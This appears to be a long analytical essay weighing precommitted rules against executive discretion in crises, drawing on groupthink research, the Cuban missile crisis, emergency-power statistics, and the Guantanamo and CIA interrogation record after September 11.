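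Another weakness of improvisation is that even an expert's good idea does little for others who must understand and copy it within seconds, unless they have seen it before. In August 1949 a wildfire cut off sixteen men in Mann Gulch, Montana. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead of him and lay down in the burnt patch so that the main fire would pass around him. He called to his men to join him, but none of them had ever seen this done, and they ran on. Thirteen died, while Dodge survived almost unhurt. The US Forest Service later taught firefighters about escape fires, and in 1957 it issued ten standing orders based on a study of fatal fires.

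### How far national emergencies are similar

All of this evidence supports using rules for problems that recur. A single surgeon may never see some of the emergencies in the Boston trial, but hospitals together see many, so researchers can write a rule and test whether it works. Governments can pool experience in the same way for floods, epidemics, bank runs and even bombings, but not for a nuclear standoff, and hardly for a decision to invade a country. Even a crisis without precedent, though, may require officials to make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, as with detention after September 11.

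Differences in feedback are a bigger problem. A nurse who gives the wrong blood often finds out within minutes, and after a crash, investigators who don't work for the airline publish what went wrong. An official who jails an innocent man as a suspected terrorist may never find out, because if no attack follows, the detention seems to have worked. This weakens Posner's argument that the executive has people with experience in countering threats. Police negotiators learn from one siege to the next, but someone can spend twenty years predicting which prisoners will become killers without learning whether the predictions were accurate. The lack of feedback weakens the case for detailed first-order rules just as much, because nobody can tell whether those rules work either.

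Leaders also get little practice. Airline captains return to the simulator at least once a year, whereas a president may face a first major attack after a few months in office. People at lower levels, such as paramedics and air traffic controllers, can drill as thoroughly as airline crews. The evidence for rehearsed rules therefore applies much better to them than to the president, though the political argument is mostly about the president.

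Letting people depart from a rule is safer in a cockpit than in a government. A captain who breaks a rule foolishly will probably die with the passengers, so the regulator can assume she had what seemed a good reason. A president who detains the wrong people isn't detained with them. He can also classify the record, while a pilot can't erase the flight recorder or decide whether the accident report is published. Aviation partly supports Posner, because nobody outside the cockpit can veto the captain's decision during the emergency. But it also relies on outsiders who can get all the evidence afterwards and have the rule changed before the next flight.

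## Comparisons of governments in crisis

Government records of a crisis are less complete than a flight recorder's, but historians eventually get minutes, memoirs and sometimes tapes. Political scientists have used these to score how leaders made decisions in dozens of crises and to see whether the careful decisions turned out better. Others have compared countries to see whether those that give their executives more discretion do better in disasters and wars. This evidence bears more directly on the political dispute than a trial of checklists does, but the lack of random assignment makes it harder to interpret.

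### Groupthink and how to score it

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis asked how intelligent advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so badly that they stop examining the alternatives. He called this groupthink. People with doubts keep quiet, and everyone else takes their silence for agreement. He recommended that leaders hold back their own opinion at first, bring in outside experts, and ask someone at each meeting to argue against the favoured plan. A president could adopt all of these second-order rules alone.

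Janis picked well-known fiascos and successes and knew how each had ended, so he could easily have found groupthink wherever he expected it. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tried a more systematic test on 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They read historical accounts of each crisis and counted how many of seven defects the president's group had shown:

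- It considered too few options.
- It didn't think through what it wanted to achieve.
- It overlooked major risks of the option it preferred.
- It made little effort to find relevant information.
- It gave too much weight to information that supported its preference.
- It never went back to options it had rejected early on.
- It made no proper plans for carrying out the decision, or for what to do if it failed.

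Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. The correlation was about 0.6 for both outcomes, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. Because there were only 19 crises, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

This fits the competence claim, but hindsight could produce the same pattern. Historians who write about a fiasco look for blunders and usually find some, but they have less reason to list the options nobody considered when they write about a success. Scorers who rely on their books can pick up this bias even if they try to ignore the outcome. Hard crises may also cause both the defects and the bad results, since a president with no good options has little to compare.

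Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best-documented of the study's 19 cases. He argued that newer evidence showed the study's sources were incomplete, and he questioned its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same journal issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. One wrong score would not necessarily overturn the study's result, but if the scorers could misjudge the best-documented crisis, their other 18 scores may be no more reliable.

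*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), by the political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow, builds on the work on the 19 crises by examining what causes the defects. It links five conditions to errors in handling information. Three concern the group's attitudes: it overrated itself, closed its mind or pressed its members to agree. The other two are that the government lacked a tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedures. The result about methodical procedures is probably the closest this research comes to testing precommitment, because a tradition must exist before the crisis. However, presidents who keep up such traditions may be more careful in general.

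In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They used case studies to code each group's structure and handling of information, and 21 foreign-policy experts rated the outcomes. Better group structure and better handling of information were both associated with better results for the national interest and less international conflict. Features of the situation mattered very little, which is some evidence against the idea that hard crises cause both poor decision-making and bad outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow's book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the analysis to 39 cases under nine administrations. According to *Group Thinking*, Fulton's (2010) review of the book, they also examined leaders' personalities, which an earlier critic could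 have blamed for both bad procedures and bad decisions.

Using separate experts to rate the outcomes was an improvement, but it doesn't remove hindsight, because the case studies were still written by people who knew what had happened. These studies also focus on the leader's own group, so they are much better evidence for internal debate than for courts or legislatures.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

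Janis advised appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured plan whatever they privately think. This advice is easy to turn into a rule and to test in a laboratory. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that heard from a sincere dissenter with groups that heard from someone told to play the part. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate they tested.

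In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey gave small groups of employees and managers a business decision and let them choose what further information to read. Groups whose members agreed from the start preferred information that supported their choice. Including people who really disagreed did more to correct this than appointing a devil's advocate.

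These experiments measured how people think and what they read, not whether anyone avoided a disaster, and the participants weren't frightened. But the results suggest a limit on second-order rules. A rule that makes someone raise objections can't make them believe those objections, and colleagues may discount a speech they know is an exercise. A better rule might give a seat to people who are likely to disagree anyway. This is a modest argument for external checks, because when opposition politicians disagree with the president, they usually mean it.

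### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned from aerial photographs that the Soviet Union was preparing nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, who debated in secret for most of a week. On the first day Kennedy and many of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites. By 20 October he had settled on a naval blockade, which he announced two days later as a "quarantine". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

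*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) examines how the thinking of Kennedy's advisers changed over the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis. In the first few days, they had time to find problems with an air strike. The air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers, and some advisers compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. A blockade, by contrast, would give Khrushchev time to back down, and Kennedy could still order an air strike if it failed. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely.

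Kennedy's delay in responding to the Soviet missiles in Cuba may have prevented a catastrophe. He and his advisers didn't know that Soviet forces there had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used if an air strike had led to an invasion. The delay also gave the Soviets time to continue work on the missile sites and make more of the missiles ready to fire. But the Soviets didn't yet know that the Americans had found the sites, so Kennedy could spend several days on a decision that had seemed to need an immediate answer.

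The missile crisis came eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, with the same president and many of the same advisers, so differences in the leaders' character can't easily explain the different results. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compares both cases with Vietnam and finds that the decisions with more groupthink tended to have a poorer process. This is partly true by definition, because some signs of groupthink are also signs of a poor process. The comparison also leaves out what Kennedy learned from the Bay of Pigs. He became far more suspicious of confident experts, and might have decided better in 1962 under almost any procedure.

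The group deserves less credit for how the crisis ended. On 27 October, most of ExComm opposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was more willing, and that evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Only a handful of advisers knew of this assurance. Posner could fairly cite it as an example of what an executive can achieve through secrecy and discretion.

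The government's lawyers had a smaller part than some of them later claimed. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer, 2018) reconstructs their role from tapes, memoirs and interviews. Robert Bauer, a former White House counsel, notes that Kennedy had decided from the start to do something about the missiles, and to tell Congress his choice without consulting it. On 18 October Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, was told to analyse America's legal rights by that evening. By then the main options were an air strike and a blockade. Kennedy didn't want to declare war, so Meeker proposed that the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body, authorise the blockade by a two-thirds vote.

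Before the Bay of Pigs, Meeker had warned that the invasion would clearly violate international law, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had asked him to stop raising the point in memos to the president. Listening to Meeker might not have exposed the plan's military weaknesses, since an illegal plan isn't necessarily a foolish one. But the episode does show that an internal reviewer's superior could simply tell him to stop objecting.

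Abram Chayes, Meeker's superior in 1962, later argued that law had helped to shape the decision on the blockade without dictating it. Bauer thinks the record shows that law mattered less than Chayes claimed. The advisers took an interest in it partly because Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told them that a legally established blockade would do more to deter the Russians. Meeker's theory did prove useful, because the OAS approved the blockade unanimously and Kennedy gained Latin America's public support. This fits Posner's view that a president's lawyers mainly enable him to act.

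The OAS vote was a weak external check. The State Department told its embassies to use whatever pressure would get prompt support, and Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen later wrote that the president would have gone ahead without the vote. Congress had even less influence. Its leaders heard about the blockade on 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced it on television, and some, including the senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright, wanted an invasion instead. An earlier vote in Congress might have pushed Kennedy towards the more dangerous option.

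Holmes could reply that the senators reacted much as ExComm had on its first day and might also have changed their minds given a week, but we have no evidence either way. The missile crisis therefore supports taking time and arguing in private much more clearly than giving outsiders a veto.

Bauer's other case, from 1940, also counts against external checks. To stop President Roosevelt from sending destroyers to Britain, Congress had banned transfers of naval equipment unless the navy certified that the equipment wasn't essential to American defence. Roosevelt's lawyers found a strained way around the law, and Britain got fifty old destroyers in exchange for leases on military bases. Few people now wish that Congress had stopped him. But historians return to 1940 and 1962 partly because the president's gamble succeeded, and a collection of secret operations that went wrong, beginning with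 the Bay of Pigs, would make the executive look much worse.

### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

A larger sample makes it harder to pick the cases that suit an argument. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which let the executive do things it can't do in normal times. In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt asked whether these powers save lives after natural disasters, which governments can't stage as they might stage a riot. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on how much an emergency adds to the executive's power, based on whether the executive may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press. They compared these scores with the number of deaths in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand.

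They expected more power to go with fewer deaths if the provisions worked as intended, but found that it went with more. Their main analysis covers 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year, from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. It controls for the number of people affected, population, income, region, type of government and deaths the year before, among other things. A score one standard deviation higher (0.18 on the scale) went with about 16 per cent more deaths (margin of error roughly 4 to 29 per cent). The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) repeats the finding.

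If extra powers cause extra deaths, this is a serious problem for defenders of executive discretion, because floods and earthquakes call for the speed that they expect concentrated power to provide. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. When a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic soon after Rafael Trujillo took power, he declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and began a dictatorship that lasted three decades.

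But this explanation is uncertain, because the link was about the same whether or not a government declared an emergency. If the extra powers caused the damage, the damage should be greater when governments could legally use them, although Bjørnskov and Voigt couldn't estimate this difference precisely. Perhaps the link exists because countries that write generous emergency powers into their constitutions also have worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors.

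Constitutions seldom change, so the evidence comes almost entirely from comparing countries. The model explains 79 per cent of the variation in deaths between countries, but only 4 per cent of the year-to-year variation within them. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 122 countries than to 1,511 observations.

The study also measures the severity of each disaster only roughly. Its estimates imply that a disaster affecting twice as many people kills only about 6 per cent more. A drought can affect millions of people and kill few, while an earthquake can affect far fewer but kill more, so two disasters counted as equally severe may have been very different. The link still held when Bjørnskov and Voigt looked separately at four types of disaster, which partly addresses this problem.

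Experience with disasters could also confound the comparison. In other work, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that disaster-prone countries allow their executives less emergency power. Rescuers in those countries presumably get more practice, which might save the lives that the 2021 paper credits to limited powers. Controlling for the previous year's deaths should deal with part of this problem. The 2021 paper also finds no sign that disaster risk shapes the provisions, but this is hard to reconcile with Bjørnskov and Voigt's other finding.

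Even taken at face value, the results support limiting an executive's powers more than requiring the executive to get someone else's approval. How easily the executive could declare an emergency had no clear overall link with deaths. Autocracies also did not clearly lose more people than parliamentary democracies, apart from a few oil-rich monarchies. Outside the rich countries of the OECD, presidential democracies lost fewer people than parliamentary ones, but this difference nearly vanishes in the full sample. The scores also don't measure how long emergency powers last, so the study doesn't test a plan like Ackerman's.

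Governments sometimes ignore constitutional rules on declaring emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (13 per cent) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because this adds a requirement that a government can violate.

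*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined the risk of abuse of emergency powers in sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Emergencies may help to cause the erosion, but a democracy in serious trouble is also more likely to declare an emergency.

### Do democracies choose better wars?

If legislatures, voters and a free press catch mistakes, democracies should choose their wars better than dictatorships do. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam concluded in *Democracies at War* (2002) that they do. In their data on wars since 1816, democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, and dictatorships won 60 per cent. When another country attacked them, democracies won 63 per cent of the time and dictatorships 34 per cent.

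Reiter and Stam offer two main explanations. Elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they start only wars they expect to win, and open debate helps them judge their chances. Soldiers from democracies also fight with more initiative. Only the first explanation supports the competence claim, since a country could have excellent soldiers and still choose its wars badly.

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes challenged Reiter and Stam's findings. They had left out wars that ended in a draw, and had counted countries that joined a war later as having started it or been its original targets. When Downes included draws and counted late joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam disputed his changes. Including draws seems right for judging leaders' decisions, because a leader who starts a war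 and fights to a draw has hardly shown good judgement. At the least, a result that depends on such choices is weak evidence. Democracies have also tended to be richer than dictatorships, and statistical controls can only partly adjust for that advantage. And a list of wars leaves out the foolish ones that a legislature or the voters prevented.

Downes also examined President Johnson's decision to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam in 1965. Johnson doubted that the United States could win, but he feared that losing South Vietnam would ruin his political standing and his domestic reforms. Fear of voters, which should have made him cautious, therefore helped push him into the war. Congress had already given him the authority in August 1964, with only two senators and no member of the House voting against. It relied on the administration's account of a reported attack on American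 ships days earlier that almost certainly never happened.

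## Detention and interrogation after 9/11

After September 11, tribunals, judges and government lawyers reviewed how the United States held and questioned its prisoners. Like Congress, most of them had to rely on the executive and saw only the evidence it gave them. Detention and interrogation should be judged separately. Officials skipped a hearing that the army already knew how to hold when they detained people. In interrogations, they set aside some rules and ignored experts, but they also got their lawyers' approval and issued detailed instructions.

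### Captives without hearings

Under the Third Geneva Convention, if there is doubt about whether a captive is a prisoner of war, his captors must treat him as one until "a competent tribunal" has decided. US Army regulations assign the decision to a panel of three officers, who hear the captive and any witnesses who are reasonably available. In the 1991 Gulf War such panels held 1,196 hearings. They classed 310 captives as prisoners of war and the rest, about three-quarters, as displaced civilians.

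In February 2002 President Bush decided that no captive from al-Qaeda or the Taliban could qualify as a prisoner of war. His administration concluded that the captives' status was not in doubt, so it held no tribunal hearings to determine it. Before Bush decided, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had argued for applying the Geneva Conventions. Bush accepted that they covered the war with the Taliban but still denied its fighters prisoner-of-war status.

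This reasoning conflated two questions. A president can decide whether Taliban fighters as a group count as prisoners of war. But whether a particular captive is a Taliban fighter is a question of fact, and the answer varies from man to man.

The question mattered because Americans had caught so few of the captives themselves. *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (2006), by the law professor Mark Denbeaux and his colleagues, analysed the military's summaries of its evidence on 517 men. US forces had captured 5 per cent of them. Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition fighting the Taliban, had handed over 86 per cent, some of them for a bounty. Holmes, who admits he is exaggerating, calls the first 700 captives "stunt doubles". A 2007 study from the US Military Academy at West Point used the same summaries and classed 73 per cent of them as describing a "demonstrated threat". Both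 studies relied on untested allegations, so neither shows how many of the men were dangerous.

According to the journalist Jane Mayer's *The Dark Side* (2008), a CIA analyst who spoke Arabic interviewed a sample of the detainees at Guantánamo in the summer of 2002 and estimated that a third of the men held there were there by mistake. When a White House lawyer asked for a review, David Addington, the vice president's counsel, refused because the president had already determined that all of them were enemy combatants.

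### What the later hearings caught

In 2004, after the Supreme Court ruled against the government, the Pentagon set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals. In their first 558 hearings they cleared 38 men, or 7 per cent. This low rate might mean that the military had made few mistakes, or that the tribunals were bad at finding them.

Huzaifa Parhat's case suggests that the tribunals missed some. The facts come from Judge Merrick Garland's opinion in *Parhat, Huzaifa v. Gates, Robert* (2008). Parhat is a Uighur, one of a mostly Muslim people in western China. He fled China in 2001 and was living in a Uighur camp in Afghanistan when American bombs destroyed it that October. He and seventeen other unarmed Uighurs crossed into Pakistan, where villagers fed them, then handed them to officials, who passed them to the US military. In 2003 a military officer reviewing his case recommended his conditional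 release.

At Parhat's hearing in December 2004, the three officers had to presume that the government's evidence was genuine and accurate unless something rebutted it. Parhat couldn't see the classified evidence, and the officer assigned to help him was neither a lawyer nor an advocate. The tribunal found no evidence that he had joined the Uighur independence group or fought the United States. But a leader of that group had run the camp, and classified documents linked the group to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, so the officers declared him an enemy combatant. They also urged the military to release him and not to return him to China, but the military kept him in detention.

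A federal appeals court ruled the finding invalid in 2008 because the documents mostly didn't give sources for their claims, so nobody could judge whether the claims were reliable. The government argued that several of the claims must be reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. Courthouse News quotes Judge Garland's reply that the government having "said it thrice" does not make an allegation true.

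According to Garland, the court ruled for Parhat because it couldn't assess the evidence, though Parhat also argued, with some support, that several key claims came from the Chinese government. Holmes overstates the ruling when he writes that evidence of deliberate Chinese disinformation led the judges to overturn the decision. Parhat finally left for Bermuda in 2009.

Parhat's tribunal got most of the facts right but reached the wrong result. The Pentagon had written a broad definition of an enemy combatant, told the tribunal's officers to trust its evidence, and remained free to ignore their advice. When officials design the review of their own decisions, they can evidently make much the same mistakes in that review.

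Judges did better when they could test the evidence and order a release. In June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that detainees had a constitutional right to habeas corpus. *No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux et al., 2012) reports that detainees won 59 per cent of the first 34 decisions it counted. In July 2010 an appeals court told trial judges to view the government's evidence less sceptically, and detainees won only one of the next 12. The government may have had stronger evidence in the later cases, but the drop is so large that the judges' reduced scepticism probably explains some of it.

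We can't tell from these cases how many of the roughly 780 men held at Guantánamo were there by mistake. In 2010 a government task force approved 126 of the remaining 240 for transfer, but it was deciding what to do with them, not whether the military had been right to capture them. Fifteen men were still held there in January 2025.

### Released detainees who fought again

Hearings can also free the wrong people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba* (2025) gives the official figures as of October 2024.

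| | Left before 22 January 2009 | Left after that date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detainees transferred | 532 | 207 | 739 |
| Confirmed as returning to terrorism or insurgency | 122 (22.9%) | 15 (7.2%) | 137 (18.5%) |
| Suspected of it | 79 (14.8%) | 18 (8.7%) | 97 (13.1%) |

"Confirmed" means the evidence makes direct involvement more likely than not, while "suspected" can rest on a single source. The totals have changed little recently; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Report Summary GTMO Reengagement* (2024) listed 136 confirmed cases two years earlier.

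Some releases from Guantánamo were serious mistakes. Said al-Shihri, whom the United States sent to Saudi Arabia in 2007, became deputy leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Abdul Qayyum Zakir, sent to Afghanistan the same year, became one of the Taliban's top commanders. Any assessment of Guantánamo that counts the innocent men held there should also count the victims of men like these.

But keeping everyone would have been a crude way to stop them. If the government had kept all 532 men who left before 2009, it would have detained 122 confirmed fighters, along with 331 men whom it doesn't suspect of fighting after their release. Some of those 331 may have been fighters when the military captured them and quit later. The official figures for "reengagement" would also include a man who had done nothing before his capture and joined an armed group afterwards because of how he had been treated.

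No court ordered the release of those 122 men. The intelligence office marks which of its categories include detainees released under a court order, and the category of early confirmed cases is not marked. The executive therefore seems to have made both kinds of error on its own, by holding men such as Parhat and releasing men such as Zakir.

After January 2009 several agencies reviewed each case together, and the countries that took detainees agreed to security conditions. The share of released detainees confirmed to have returned to fighting then fell by about two-thirds. The later group has had less time to return to fighting, although most of its members had left by January 2017. They were also older and often went to different countries. So the reviews can't be credited with the whole decline, but individual review doesn't seem to have made releases more dangerous.

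Skipping the hearings probably caused many of the mistaken detentions. The procedure already existed, and in 1991 it had sorted over a thousand people during a short war. Hearings would have caused little delay, because the captives were already in custody. Panels that met near the place of capture within weeks could also have questioned people whom no officer in Cuba would ever meet. They would have missed good liars, and the work would have been harder than in 1991, when many captives were plainly refugees, but the results could hardly have been worse than with no hearings at all.

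The case also supports making rules before a crisis. The army's hearing procedure, written in calmer times, was fairer than the one the Pentagon wrote in 2004, when it had two years of detentions to defend. But the old procedure was a weak precommitment, because the president set it aside with one decision.

### Al-Qahtani and the field manual

The military and the CIA ran separate interrogation programmes. Army Field Manual 34-52 governed the military's. It suggests approaches such as flattery and bans force, partly because people in pain say whatever they think the interrogator wants to hear. According to Holmes, a small group around Vice President Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, put the manual aside to get more flexibility. They didn't consult State Department experts on the laws of war or FBI experts on questioning suspects.

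Military interrogators used the new methods on Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi who officials believed was al-Qaeda's intended twentieth hijacker. An immigration officer had turned him away at Orlando airport in August 2001. In November 2002, when he had been in custody for nearly a year, the interrogators began questioning him for up to twenty hours a day, and they continued for about seven weeks. Holmes points out that whatever al-Qahtani had known about al-Qaeda's plans was a year old by then.

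According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008), lawyers for all the armed services raised serious objections when officers at Guantánamo asked for permission to use harsher methods. The legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, began a proper review, but the chairman cut it short. Rumsfeld approved most of the methods on 2 December without a full review.

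Rumsfeld withdrew that approval six weeks later, after Alberto Mora, the navy's top lawyer, threatened to put his objections in a signed memo. This is unusually good evidence that an earlier review might have worked, because the same defence secretary changed his mind once he had to deal with the objections. However, in April 2003 he approved another list, which was milder than the first but still went beyond the manual in places.

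The Pentagon said in 2005 that al-Qahtani had identified about thirty of Osama bin Laden's bodyguards among the other detainees. His lawyer later said that he had withdrawn the statements he made under coercion. Holmes judges that little useful intelligence was gained. The harm to the case against him is easier to establish. Susan Crawford, the official in charge of the military trials, told the *Washington Post* in 2009 that she had refused to let his prosecution go ahead because he had been tortured. The United States sent him to a psychiatric facility in Saudi Arabia in 2022 without ever trying him.

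### The CIA's programme and its lawyers

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the most detailed account of what the CIA did. The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. They interviewed no CIA officers because a criminal investigation was under way for most of that time, so they used older interviews. The study is therefore more reliable on what the CIA wrote down than on why its officers acted as they did. Republican members took no part in it, according to KEYT. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes their complaint that the study was a "prosecutor's brief", a phrase they borrowed from the CIA's director, John Brennan.

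The committee counted 119 detainees and found that at least 26 of them did not meet the standard for detention in the president's order. The CIA held two men solely on information made up by another detainee, whom it had interrogated coercively. In one case of wrongful detention, the CIA took no action against an officer because its director thought "mistakes should be expected in a business filled with uncertainty". He preferred that officers see too many connections rather than too few. That preference is dangerous in an agency that can lock people up without a hearing, though it may be reasonable for an analyst following leads.

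The CIA had reason to doubt coercive interrogation before it adopted the practice. In 1989 it had told Congress that inhumane techniques don't produce intelligence and will probably produce false answers. In 2002 it did not review the experience behind that statement or ask other agencies' interrogators for advice. It relied instead on two contract psychologists, neither of whom had ever worked as an interrogator. They adapted their methods from an Air Force course that prepares American personnel for capture by an enemy that ignores the Geneva Conventions.

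The CIA had time to consult the government's interrogation experts before the harsh interrogation began. Its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, was in custody by the end of March 2002, and the harsh interrogation began in August. According to the committee, he spent 47 days that summer alone in his cell without being questioned, so consulting the experts then would not have delayed his questioning.

The CIA did consult lawyers, and on 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel approved ten techniques. The office relied on the CIA's assurance that the interrogators were certain Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks, without checking the facts itself. Within about a week of starting, the interrogators told headquarters that he probably had no new information about current threats, but the harsh phase continued for roughly another two weeks.

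The lawyers' approval is a problem for any simple version of the competence claim, because an internal check operated and the officials waited for its answer. The lawyers were asked whether the methods were legal, but their answer also depended on whether the methods worked. In 2005 and 2007 their office found the techniques lawful partly on the grounds that they had produced intelligence that saved lives, and it again took the CIA's word for this instead of checking independently.

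The CIA also had instructions, as Posner's example of the waterboarding protocol shows. The instructions probably did some good. The worst management the committee describes was at a site it calls COBALT, which opened in September 2002 under a junior officer with no relevant experience. Untrained officers there used unapproved methods, and a detainee died that November, apparently of cold. The CIA's director did not issue formal guidelines for interrogation and confinement until January 2003, by which time 40 of the 119 detainees had already been in custody. Even after that, the rules did not reliably constrain officers. Over the life of the programme, the CIA used its techniques on at least 17 people without headquarters' permission.

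The rules may have made the interrogations less chaotic, but they did not test the assumption that a frightened and exhausted prisoner will tell the truth. The people best placed to question that assumption had trouble getting access or information. The CIA refused the FBI director's requests for access to its detainees. At the White House's direction, Powell and Rumsfeld got no details of the programme until September 2003. According to a CIA email from that July, the White House feared Powell "would blow his stack" if he heard about it.

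### What the CIA learned from coercion

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA used the techniques on at least 39 of the 119 detainees, and seven of the 39 produced no intelligence reports. The other 32 did, but we can't tell from this whether the techniques were the reason. The CIA usually began using them as soon as a detainee arrived, so in most cases there was no earlier period of ordinary questioning to compare with.

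The committee examined 20 of the successes that the CIA most often credited to the techniques and rejected the CIA's claim in every case. In some cases it found no connection between the success and anything a detainee had said during or after coercion. In the others, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the techniques began. The CIA published a rebuttal and, according to Time, disputed the committee's view of all but two of the cases. Brennan admitted that the agency had made mistakes but said that interrogating the detainees had helped to stop attacks and save lives. Six of the committee's seven Republicans also believed that the programme had saved lives.

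Hassan Ghul's case shows why the two sides couldn't agree. Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative captured in Iraq in 2004, talked freely to the CIA for two days and described a courier who probably worked for bin Laden. The CIA then moved him to another site and used its techniques on him. The committee holds that he gave his valuable information before the move. The CIA replied that he had been speculating then, and gave firmer details about the courier only after it used the techniques. Even if the CIA is right, Ghul might have given the same details if ordinary questioning had continued.

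Brennan more or less conceded this at a press conference in December 2014, when he said that nobody could know whether the techniques had caused detainees to give useful information. His point is fair, but it hurts the CIA's case more than the committee's, because the agency had told the Justice Department for years that the techniques were necessary. To justify that claim, the agency had to know that nothing milder would have worked.

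The CIA might have learned more if it had studied whether its techniques worked. Its inspector general asked for such a study, but the committee found that no credible one was ever done. Contractors with a financial interest in continuing the program wrote some of the internal assessments. In 2004, two senior officers decided that they couldn't measure the techniques' effectiveness without breaking federal rules on human experiments. The same kind of rule had held up the Michigan hygiene checklist, but at the CIA it stopped only the measurement, and the interrogations continued.

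### Research on rapport

The FBI's approach relies on building rapport, which means treating the suspect with respect and giving him reasons to cooperate. In 2002 its advocates had long experience but very little research to support it. There is more research now, partly because the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a joint body the Obama administration created in 2009, funded studies.

In the most relevant study, *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), Laurence Alison, Emily Alison and colleagues coded 418 videos (288 hours) of British police questioning people whom courts later convicted of terrorist offences. They scored how the officers behaved, how the suspects responded and how much useful information came out. Officers who showed empathy and respected the suspect's right to choose whether to talk met less resistance and learned more. Even a little sarcasm or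 hostility was associated with learning less. Officers may find it easier to be pleasant to a suspect who is already talking, so some of the effect may run the other way. British police also don't use anything like the CIA's techniques, so the study compares respectful questioning with sarcastic or hostile questioning and doesn't test those techniques.

For *Interviewing High Value Detainees* (2014), Jane Goodman-Delahunty, Natalie Martschuk and Mandeep Dhami interviewed 34 practitioners and 30 former detainees from several countries who had been through harsher interrogations. Early disclosure was about fourteen times as likely when the interrogator had tried to build rapport. This is some evidence against the usual objection that rapport takes too long when a bomb may be about to go off. But people's memories of their own interrogations are weak evidence, and with so few interviews the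 true figure could be much lower.

Experiments can show what an interrogation method causes, but only when the stakes are low. Typically, researchers tempt some students to cheat on a task and then question everyone. Christian Meissner and colleagues combined a dozen such experiments in *Accusatorial and Information-Gathering Interrogation Methods* (2014). Accusing people and dismissing their denials produced more true confessions than plain questioning, but also more false ones. Open questions and rapport produced more true confessions without adding false ones. If this carries over to terrorism, pressure would get the authorities more statements, but each would be less reliable.

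Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) studied about 500 American service members at military survival schools, the kind of course that the CIA's contractors copied. Each went through a high-stress interrogation, which included physical confrontation, and a low-stress one. A day after their release, those who saw a live line-up correctly identified the low-stress interrogator 62 per cent of the time, but the high-stress interrogator only 30 per cent of the time. They had every reason to answer correctly, so coercion may damage the memories interrogators want, even in someone who is trying to help.

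The evidence now favours rapport as the general method of interrogation, and no comparable body of evidence supports coercion. However, no ethical study can compare rapport with waterboarding directly. The research also doesn't prove that coercion never yields true and urgent information, and it probably sometimes does.

### Whether more review would have stopped it

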